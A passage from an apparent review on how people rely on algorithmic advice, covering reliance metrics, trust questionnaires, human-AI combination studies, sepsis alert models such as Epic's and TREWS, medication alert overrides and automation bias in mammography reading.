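Here the left side is 4 and the right side is 8, which accounts for the four-payment gap.

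Added together, the two measures also help show whether a person can tell right advice from wrong. Only a sum above 1 suggests that they can, because anyone who switches at the same rate whether the advice is right or wrong will have measures that add up to 1. The analyst switched in 60% of the cases where the advice was right (12 of 20) and in 60% of those where it was wrong (6 of 10). She would have done equally well on average by ignoring the payments and following the system in a random 60% of disagreements. Her agreement rate doesn't show this, because it counts all 88 payments on which she ended up agreeing with the system, including 70 on which she agreed before she saw its advice.

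The same check is useful for real data. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice that was wrong half the time by design. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance 71.9%. These add up to barely more than 100%, about what one would expect from people who stick to their first answer 70% of the time whether the advice is right or wrong, although Schemmer and colleagues took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. When the system highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9%, a borderline significant change, while relative self-reliance stayed about the same at 69.5%. This is slightly better evidence that people could tell right advice from wrong, though still weak.

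### When the advice is on the screen from the start

Many systems show their advice as soon as the user opens a case, so nobody records what the user would have decided alone. If the system in the example did this, researchers would know only that the analyst was right on 77 of the 85 payments where the system was right, and on 4 of the 15 where it was wrong.

The first figure, 91%, overstates how well she used good advice, because she needed no advice for 65 of those 77 payments. The second figure overstates her over-reliance. She made 11 errors after wrong advice, and a researcher without her first answers would count them all as over-reliance, although she would have made five of them anyway. In the other six, she changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the system's advice.

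The two-stage design changes the behaviour it measures. Someone who has just committed to an answer has already thought about the case and may be reluctant to change it. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why their participants followed so little of the good advice. They suggest using data from people who worked without advice to predict what each user would have answered alone, but this would also be an approximation. Since deciding first may reduce over-reliance, two-stage experiments may underestimate how often people follow wrong advice in workplaces that show it immediately. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used the two-stage design, at least in part.

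### Relying at the wrong rate or on the wrong cases

A person can lose accuracy by following advice too often or too rarely overall, or by following it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two losses. It starts with the reliance level, the probability that a person adopts the advice when it differs from her own judgement. The analyst adopted the advice in 18 of 30 disagreements, so her reliance level is 0.6.

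They then compare her result with three others:

- The baseline is the better of always following the person and always following the system, here 85.
- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who draws the best possible conclusion from everything visible in each case. If the payments held enough clues to settle every disagreement, this would be 95.
- The constrained benchmark is the score of the same ideal decision-maker when she has to follow the system exactly as often as the analyst did. She would use all 18 switches on payments where the advice was right, and so get 65 + 18 + 10 = 93.

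The analyst therefore loses 95 − 93 = 2 payments by relying at the wrong rate, and 93 − 81 = 12 by choosing the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between benchmark and baseline, which is the most that combining the two judgements could add:

reliance loss = (95 − 93) / (95 − 85) = 0.2

discrimination loss = (93 − 81) / (95 − 85) = 1.2

The losses add up to more than 1 because the pair did worse than the baseline.

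Under these definitions, the ideal level of reliance is 20/30, or 0.67, so the analyst slightly under-relies on the system even though she accepted wrong advice six times. This helps explain how many experiments can find that people with advice do worse than the AI alone, which suggests they follow it too little, and also that most of the damage comes from accepting wrong advice. Both can happen when people follow the system about as often as they should, but in the wrong cases.

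The benchmark depends on what the analyst can see. If nothing on the screen distinguishes the system's errors from its successes, no analyst can reach 95, and the best policy is to always follow the more accurate party. That policy gives 85 right decisions and 15 errors that the analyst could not reasonably have avoided. Guo and colleagues used a generous estimate of the benchmark for their main results and report that a more cautious estimate supports the same conclusions.

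Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In the first, Bansal and colleagues had given people advice on law school admission test questions and suspected that explanations caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the advice too often, but this barely reduced their performance. Nearly all the loss came from following the advice on the wrong questions, so only making these people more sceptical would have left most of it in place.

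In the second experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at the task than they were. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human judgements, so the experiment was very unlikely to show a person and the AI together outperforming the AI alone. The third, by Fogliato and colleagues, compared people who saw a prediction of re-arrest immediately with people who first made their own. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In the re-analysis, people who predicted first had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Predicting first therefore seems to have brought the rate at which people followed the advice closer to the ideal, without helping them recognise when to follow it.

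The framework assumes a choice between two answers, so it does not yet cover decisions such as a drug dose, where a physician can settle on a figure between her own and the system's.

### What questionnaires measure

Questionnaires are cheaper than two-stage experiments and can reach people whose decisions researchers can't observe. One of the best known is the human-computer trust scale that Madsen and Gregor published in 2000 for users of intelligent decision aids. Users rate how much they agree with 25 statements, five for each component of trust: perceived reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. Researchers have given the scale to power grid operators, among others.

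A high score doesn't always mean that a user relies on the system correctly. One of the faith statements says that the user believes the system's advice even when not certain that it is correct. A user who strongly agrees may have learned from experience that the system is reliable, or may have stopped checking its advice. The scale can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't measure how well the system performs.

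Scores on such questionnaires predict behaviour only moderately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's self-reported reliance and how often they followed the AI's recommendations was 0.425, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report lower reliance, so a campaign to raise scores could discourage them from checking it.

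Trust is linked even more weakly to whether people followed the right advice. Schemmer and colleagues found that people who trusted the system more had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, but both effects were small (standardised coefficients of 0.06 and −0.05). Average trust was also almost the same in the experiment's two groups, at 4.40 out of 7 with highlighted words and 4.45 without, although relative AI reliance was nine percentage points higher in the group with highlighted words.

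Ratings can also change when the system has not. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) kept a simulated system's accuracy constant. People who reviewed the objects it detected in images thought it was getting worse, while people who reviewed how it classified texts by topic thought it was getting better. In the image task, people who corrected the boxes the system drew around objects also gave it lower accuracy ratings than people who only marked its answers right or wrong.

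Measurement error explains only part of the gap between ratings and behaviour. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on a system to save time or to find out what it can do. A questionnaire may therefore measure such a person's attitude accurately and still predict their decisions badly.

### Whether people and systems do better together

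Many experiments report the accuracy of people alone, of the system alone, and of the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a preregistered meta-analysis of such experiments. Of the 5,126 papers found in the search, 74 met the criteria. They contained 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 separate results. The meta-analysis pooled these results using Hedges' *g*, the difference in average performance measured in standard deviations.

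People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39). The analyst in the worked example fits this pattern: her 81 with the system lies between her 75 alone and the system's 85.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments in which the interface and the AI's accuracy (73%) were the same across different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right and the pair got 69%. On images of birds, people alone got 81% and the pair got 90%. They suggest that people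 who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the advice, though they can't test this directly with their data.

The type of task also mattered. Tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, as most clinicians and fraud analysts do with a recommendation, showed a loss of 0.27. Open-ended creative tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, showed a gain of 0.19, but this was based on only 34 results and could have been chance. Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate, fixed parts of the task.

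These averages need some caution because results varied too much between experiments for any single figure to describe them well, and participants ranged from doctors to crowd workers doing unfamiliar tasks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss disappears in studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, but a larger update from the same research group doesn't support the idea that pairs were catching up. That update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), found a gain of 0.53 over people alone across 1,955 results. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the pair did worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

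This doesn't show that a hospital or bank should remove the person. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the useful test is whether people do better with the system than alone. Their figures also come mostly from laboratory tasks, which may not resemble how organisations divide the work.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists have given two apparently opposite accounts of how people react to advice from a computer. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In most of their experiments, participants forecast outcomes such as the success of business school students. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how accurate they were. Participants then chose whether to tie their pay to the model's forecasts or to a human's, usually their own. Those who had seen the model's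 forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

Logg, Minson and Moore reported "algorithm appreciation" in 2019. Their participants made a numerical estimate, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, then received a figure as advice and could revise their answer. Some believed that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people, although the figure was the same. The researchers measured the weight of advice:

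(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 70 kg, receives the advice 80 kg and revises their estimate to 74 kg gives the advice a weight of 0.4, because they moved 4 of the 10 kg towards it. People gave more weight to advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it.

The findings are compatible because the experiments tested different situations. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) let some participants see the model make mistakes, and those who had not seen them were fairly willing to bet on it. Logg and colleagues gave no feedback on the advice. Dietvorst's participants also had to commit to one forecaster for a whole series of forecasts, whereas Logg's could move part of the way towards each piece of advice. Logg and colleagues mainly compared the algorithm with other people's advice, and the preference for the algorithm weakened when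 participants chose between its estimate and their own.

Neither experiment measured whether people relied on advice appropriately in individual cases. A high weight of advice is good only if the advice is better than the first estimate. In the 2015 experiments, people who bet on themselves made a mistake because the model was more accurate on average, but their choice doesn't show whether people could have recognised the model's worst forecasts.

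A nurse in her first week with a sepsis model is closer to Logg's participants, but a month of false alarms would bring her closer to Dietvorst's. Professional experience may make a difference even before the false alarms. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

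## Hospital alerts and the effect of false alarms

A nurse who uses a sepsis model will probably see many more false alarms than true ones, even if the model is good. Most of her patients do not have sepsis, so even a small error rate among them can produce more alerts than all the septic patients do. The number of false alarms she sees also depends on how the hospital uses the model's score.

### From a risk score to an alert

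The Epic Sepsis Model, which the software company Epic Systems offers to hospitals that use its electronic records, gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The hospital chooses the threshold for an alert. It can also mute repeat alerts for some hours, sort alerts by urgency, or hold them back while staff are already treating the patient. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) lists such measures as ways to limit the damage from false alarms.

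The best threshold depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Suppose a patient has sepsis with probability *p*. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alert, which includes the nurse's time and any needless tests or antibiotics, and let C_FN be the extra harm when a septic patient triggers no alert. Raising an alert costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP on average, and raising none costs *p* × C_FN. The alert is worthwhile if

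*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a hospital considers a missed case 19 times as bad as a false alert, it should set the alert threshold at a predicted risk of 1/20, or 5%. Alerts for patients just above this threshold will be false about 19 times in 20, and the hospital should still want them. A large share of false alerts therefore does not prove that the threshold is badly set.

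The formula needs a true probability, which many models do not supply. For example, a score of 60 from the Epic model does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). A hospital has to check its own records to see how often patients with a given score had sepsis.

It also assumes that each false alert does the same harm, however many there are. But if the tenth false alert of a shift makes a nurse slower to respond to a real alert that follows, the harm includes that delay as well as the minutes she spent on the false one. A threshold that is right for each alert on its own can therefore be too low for a whole ward.

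### Why a good model can give mostly false alarms

The share of alerts that are true is the positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on the model's sensitivity (the share of septic patients who trigger an alert), its specificity (the share of other patients who don't) and the base rate of sepsis:

PPV = sensitivity × base rate / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The table applies this to 1,000 patients and a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

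| | Base rate 5% | Base rate 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with sepsis | 50 | 10 |
| True alerts | 40 | 8 |
| False alerts | 95 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 40/135, about 30% | 8/107, about 7% |

At a base rate of 1%, staff get roughly 12 false alerts for each true one. The number of false alerts is almost the same in both columns, but the 1% column has far fewer true ones.

Dutta and colleagues found similar figures in real data when they ran the second version of the Epic model at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the northeastern United States, without showing clinicians the scores. Of 198,494 hospital visits, 2.9% involved sepsis. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the model flagged 82.4% of the septic patients and 19.3% of the others, so its PPV was only 11.4%. That is about 24 true alerts and 187 false ones per 1,000 visits. These alerts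 are better than none only if the benefit of catching one case outweighs the harm of about eight false alerts. Dutta and colleagues' own analysis likewise found a net benefit only where false alarms did little harm.

### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

When an alert appears, a nurse can act on it, which researchers on warning systems call compliance. When no alert appears, she can turn to other patients, assuming the system would have warned her of any danger. This is reliance on silence. A nurse who is slow to respond to alerts may still rely heavily on silence, and one who responds to every alert may rely on it little.

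False alarms mainly reduce compliance, which is a clinician's readiness to act on an alert. If nine of the last ten alerts were false, she has little reason to drop what she is doing for the next one. Missed cases mainly reduce her reliance on silence, because when a patient deteriorates without an alert, she learns that she has to keep checking for herself. Lowering the alert threshold produces more false alarms and fewer missed cases, so it tends to weaken compliance and strengthen reliance on silence.

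Both kinds of behaviour can be reasonable with the same model. In the example with a 5% base rate, 865 of the 1,000 patients trigger no alert, and 10 of these have sepsis. A patient without an alert therefore has a 1.2% risk of sepsis, compared with 5% for all patients, which justifies checking that patient less often. A patient with an alert has a 30% risk, which justifies examining that patient promptly but not giving antibiotics to everyone with an alert.

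The two effects overlap in practice because a nurse who decides that a system is poor may stop relying on both its alerts and its silence. She also sees false alarms as they happen, whereas a missed case may not be discovered until a colleague's shift. Silence can even mean that the alarm has failed, as happened in an Ohio grid control room before the 2003 blackout.

Alert fatigue is the loss of compliance after many false or unhelpful alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how clinicians can get used to dismissing false alerts and then overlook alerts that could have prevented harm. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Ancker and colleagues in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert when a patient's visit produced more of them. Fatigue may explain this, but complicated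 patients also produce more alerts and leave less time for each. The same review describes a hospital where prescribers received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to give 75% fewer alerts, after which clinicians accepted it better.

### Medication alerts

Much of the evidence on alert fatigue comes from prescribing software, which warns a physician if, for example, a new drug could interact with one the patient already takes. A physician who prescribes the drug anyway overrides the alert.

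*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such alerts. Physicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts. In many of the studies, pharmacists or physicians then checked patients' records to judge whether the overrides were appropriate. The table gives the lowest and highest figures from the individual studies, which differ somewhat from the limits in the review's summary for some alert types.

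| Type of alert | Share overridden | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |

An override rate alone does not show under-reliance. Physicians dismissed most allergy alerts, and reviewers nearly always agreed with the physicians, often because the patient had already taken the drug without a reaction. Physicians dismissed kidney alerts about as often, but some studies found that most of those overrides were mistakes.

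The share judged appropriate for drug interactions ranges from 0% to 84%, and both extremes come from intensive care. Physicians in similar units are unlikely to differ that much, so differences in the alerts and the reviewers' criteria probably explain a good part of the gap. Reviewers within a study agreed closely, but that shows only that they applied their criteria consistently.

An override also did not always mean that the physician had rejected the alert. The most common reasons physicians gave for overriding included plans to monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended. The software counted these responses as overrides, although the alert may have led the physician to take more care.

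*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, one of the studies in the review, gives the clearest evidence of under-reliance. Physicians overrode 78.2% of 4,120 kidney alerts. Reviewers examined 289 of these overrides and judged only 29.4% appropriate. Forty prescribers, fewer than one in ten, triggered almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5% of them, while the others overrode 70% on average. This pattern is consistent with alert fatigue, though these prescribers may also have had different patients.

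*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports the opposite result. Reviewers examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts were often overridden and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. Physicians had not overridden 182 of the 382 alerts, so at least 154 of those were irrelevant. A hospital that tried to lower its override rate could easily lead physicians to accept more irrelevant alerts, which takes time and may cause them to change good prescriptions.

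*Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most alerts had appropriate content, but many were not relevant to the particular patient. A warning that two drugs can interact is of little use to a physician who chose the combination on purpose and is already monitoring the patient.

Physicians also seem to consider the patient's history when they dismiss alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. From 2020 to 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%), with no clear trend over the years. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients with a record of earlier use, and the figures imply a rate of about 4% for all other patients. Clinicians who had stopped reading the alerts would not show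 such a difference. The override rates don't show whether earlier use made the drug safe for these patients.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis alerts are harder to assess because physicians often disagree about whether a patient has sepsis. Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model used a form of logistic regression, and its inputs included whether a patient was already receiving antibiotics.

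In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. They found an AUC of 0.63 (random guessing would give 0.5), below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the threshold they tested, 18% of stays triggered an alert, and only 12% of those stays involved sepsis. The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

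These figures show that the absence of an alert was very weak evidence that a patient did not have sepsis. About 6.6% of all stays involved sepsis, compared with 5.4% of the stays without an alert, so nurses had little reason to be less watchful when no alert appeared.

Part of the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's comes from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns partly to predict what clinicians are about to do, and an alert is of little use to a hospital when staff already suspect sepsis. The Michigan researchers therefore excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened.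 Of the patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time.

Healthcare IT News reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit physicians and nurses. That would reduce alert fatigue, but the model would then miss even more than two-thirds of sepsis cases. Changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, and with an AUC of 0.63, no threshold keeps both error rates low.

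Later studies mostly supported the Michigan findings. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65, though results varied greatly between hospitals. Dutta and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Kamran and colleagues, in which the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than chance, when they counted only scores from before treatment began.

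### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses boosted trees, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. The new version was better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. With thresholds set for each version to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the new version's PPV was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

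Sepsis was rarest at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where it occurred in 1.8% of the visits analysed, yet the PPV there was 20%. At Michigan, the base rate was 4.1% but the PPV was only 13%, because the model wrongly flagged 17% of non-septic patients, compared with 4% at MetroHealth. Michigan also needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

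The 60% figure leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, which excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of septic patients. If Michigan's excluded patients are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of the cases there. However, a warning might have been of little use for the excluded patients, because they already met the criteria for sepsis within an hour.

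Counting patients also understates how many false alerts staff see, since the model scores each patient repeatedly. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), a preprint, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues evaluated the model on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. They used the version Epic had not adapted to local patients, and clinicians did not see its scores. When they judged each stay by its highest relevant score, the PPV was 14.5%, or 6 false alerts for each true one. When they checked at regular intervals whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The stricter count seems harsh because it treats an alert nine hours before sepsis as false, but it is closer to what a nurse experiences when alerts keep appearing.

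Wong and colleagues found that muting repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, though most of those that remained would still be false. But Tuttle and colleagues found that, by their stricter count, muting lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an alert early in their stay, and muting can then suppress the next alert when sepsis is close. Muting can therefore improve compliance with alerts, but it makes relying on their absence more dangerous, because no alert may mean either that the patient's score is low or that the system is muting a high one.

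Whether an alert counts as false depends on the definition used. At Mass General Brigham, the PPV was 11.4% under the definition researchers use most, 6.8% under one based on US hospital quality reporting and 5.9% under one designed for public health surveillance. Physicians reading the same record could also disagree about whether an alert was correct.

There is better evidence that the new version adds to what clinicians already know. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that physicians order when they suspect sepsis), the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no drop under the research definition when they counted only scores from before antibiotics or blood cultures. But the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first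 lactate order. Some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis early at their hospitals therefore probably came from patients whom clinicians were already investigating.

### TREWS and its users

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, was much more successful at getting clinicians to respond. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield et al., 2022) reports that TREWS screened 469,419 visits at five hospitals over two years and produced 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of these, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. The system's sensitivity was 82%.

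Henry and colleagues report that in most other systems, users respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts unless the hospital assigns staff to deal with them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) cites a health system where staff acknowledged 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. These figures measure what people enter on the screen. A nurse may go straight to the patient without acknowledging an alert, or acknowledge it just to close the window.

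The 38% also records what clinicians concluded, and some of the alerts they rejected may have been right, so it is not quite a PPV. Henry and colleagues had no records of how the rule-based alert that TREWS replaced had performed, but the 38% still compares well with results for similar rules elsewhere, where studies found that fewer than 20% of flagged patients had sepsis.

The developers of TREWS gave up some warning time to get this response. The hospital's clinicians had asked for alerts they could verify, so the developers delayed each one until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. A physician who went to the bedside could then usually see something wrong. An earlier alert might be just as accurate but seem false to a physician who finds no symptoms.

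Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 physicians and nurses at one of the hospitals. None fully understood the TREWS model, and some wrongly thought that it checked readings against fixed limits, as the old alert had. This did not seem to discourage them. They had learned to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved with different patients, and through colleagues' recommendations and published tests. They also kept its limitations in mind, and one emergency physician said that "[the system] can't help you with what it can't see."

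Several interviewees worried that colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves, but the interviews can't show whether this happened. They come from a single hospital where staff had helped set up the system, and Henry and colleagues accept that its warm reception there may not be typical.

In a separate study, also from 2022, Adams and colleagues compared death rates among 6,877 patients with sepsis according to whether a clinician had confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) in patients with a prompt confirmation, a relative reduction of 18.7%. If the prompt response caused the whole difference, it would have prevented about one death for every 30 of these patients.

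The TREWS study did not randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly, as *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* points out. A nurse on an understaffed night shift may be late both in confirming an alert and in providing the patient's other care. Patients with typical symptoms may be easier both to diagnose and to treat. Statistical adjustment can remove such differences only if the records capture them. The study also had no comparison group treated without TREWS, so it provides better evidence about responding promptly to alerts than about installing the system.

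Later accounts often omit this caution. Mirugwe calls the study a trial that showed reduced mortality, and *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* treats it as evidence that alerts can improve outcomes. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* credits the introduction of TREWS with getting antibiotics to patients 1.85 hours sooner, but that figure also comes from a comparison between patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly and the rest.

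### When a treated patient looks like a false alarm

A correct sepsis alert can look like a false alarm if treatment succeeds. Researchers usually count a patient as septic only if the record shows both organ dysfunction and signs that clinicians suspected an infection. If an alert leads a physician to give antibiotics early and the patient's organs never begin to fail, researchers will usually count the patient as not having had sepsis.

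When physicians prevent sepsis by acting on alerts, the model's PPV appears lower because the records don't include the prevented cases. Suppose that 30 of 100 alerts concern patients who would develop sepsis without treatment. Physicians treat 20 of the 30 early and prevent sepsis in 10 of them. The records then contain 20 cases, so the PPV appears to be 20% instead of 30%. If the physicians had treated all 30 early with the same success rate, it would appear to be 15%.

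Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. The usual research definition of sepsis treats a culture and antibiotics as evidence of a suspected infection, and clinicians often order both because of an alert. A patient whose organs are failing for another reason may then count as septic. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, but note that the rate of sepsis did not change after hospitals switched to the new version. But the hospitals had already been using the original version's alerts, so the earlier rate may already have included such cases.

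Untreated sepsis does not enter these statistics, because without cultures and antibiotics a patient does not meet the definition. If the model gives no alert and clinicians also miss the illness, the absence of an alert is recorded as correct. The missed cases that should make clinicians rely less on the absence of an alert are therefore the hardest for a hospital to find.

Clinicians who learn from experience face the same problem, because a patient's recovery after treatment doesn't show whether the alert was right. A physician gets clearer feedback if she dismisses an alert and the patient then develops sepsis. Some of the clinicians whom Henry and colleagues interviewed said that an experience like this would persuade them to act on alerts before symptoms appeared. A physician's trust may therefore depend heavily on a few alerts she wrongly ignored. A colleague who responds promptly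 to every alert may see only patients who turned out fine.

Running a model silently, as Dutta and colleagues did, prevents its alerts from influencing the results, although clinicians still treat patients based on their own suspicions. A silent test can't show how people respond to alerts, and it isn't always possible. Wong and colleagues could not test both versions silently because their hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

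Comparing death rates before and after a hospital introduces alerts can overstate their benefit, because staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the average death rate even if no patient does better. Dutta and colleagues raise this objection to a study by Cull and colleagues, which found 44% lower odds of in-hospital death from sepsis after an alert based on the Epic model was introduced. The same problem may also affect *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, which combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts.

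Random assignment deals with most of these problems if researchers identify sepsis the same way whether or not staff receive alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found only one randomized trial among 11 studies of machine learning in emergency care. In that trial, at a single centre in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care.

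## Diagnosis with machine advice on the screen

A sepsis alert may concern a patient at the other end of the ward, but a radiologist who gets advice about a mammogram has the image in front of her and can look again if she doubts the advice. Even when doctors could check the advice this way, they went along with most of the system's mistakes in some experiments and ignored nearly all of its good advice in others. Differences in experimental design explain much of this conflict.

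### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps determine the next step in a patient's care. A suggested category, supposedly from an AI system, appeared beside each mammogram. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

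| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct, so experience made a visible difference only when it was wrong. With wrong suggestions, even the very experienced readers got more than half of the ratings wrong. The inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow suggestions that were too high, which in a clinic could lead to needless follow-up tests.

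The researchers did not compare these results with how the radiologists performed without AI, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging mentioned in its report on the study. Part of the fall from 80% to 20% may therefore reflect help from correct suggestions, or mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway, rather than harm from bad advice.

The AI was also simulated, and the researchers decided where it would go wrong. A real model makes mistakes on images that are difficult for it. Some of these images would be difficult for a radiologist too, while on others the mistake would look obviously wrong to her, so real mistakes could be harder or easier to catch than the invented ones.

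The 30% error rate in the main set also affects the results. At that rate, the inexperienced readers' overall accuracy is about 62%. If they responded in the same way to a system that was wrong 5% of the time, their accuracy would be about 77%. But they might respond differently, because people with other work to do tend to monitor a very reliable system less closely. Bad advice would therefore probably mislead radiologists less often in practice than in the experiment, but they may be more likely to follow a wrong suggestion when one does appear.

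Readers also behave differently in a test than at work. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer. The radiologists who first read these images in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, flagged 34%. Radiologists who read the same images in the study flagged 59%. With AI support they flagged 46%, finding 23 fewer cancers but raising 69 fewer false alarms. The AI mostly corrected over-flagging that had not occurred in the original screening.

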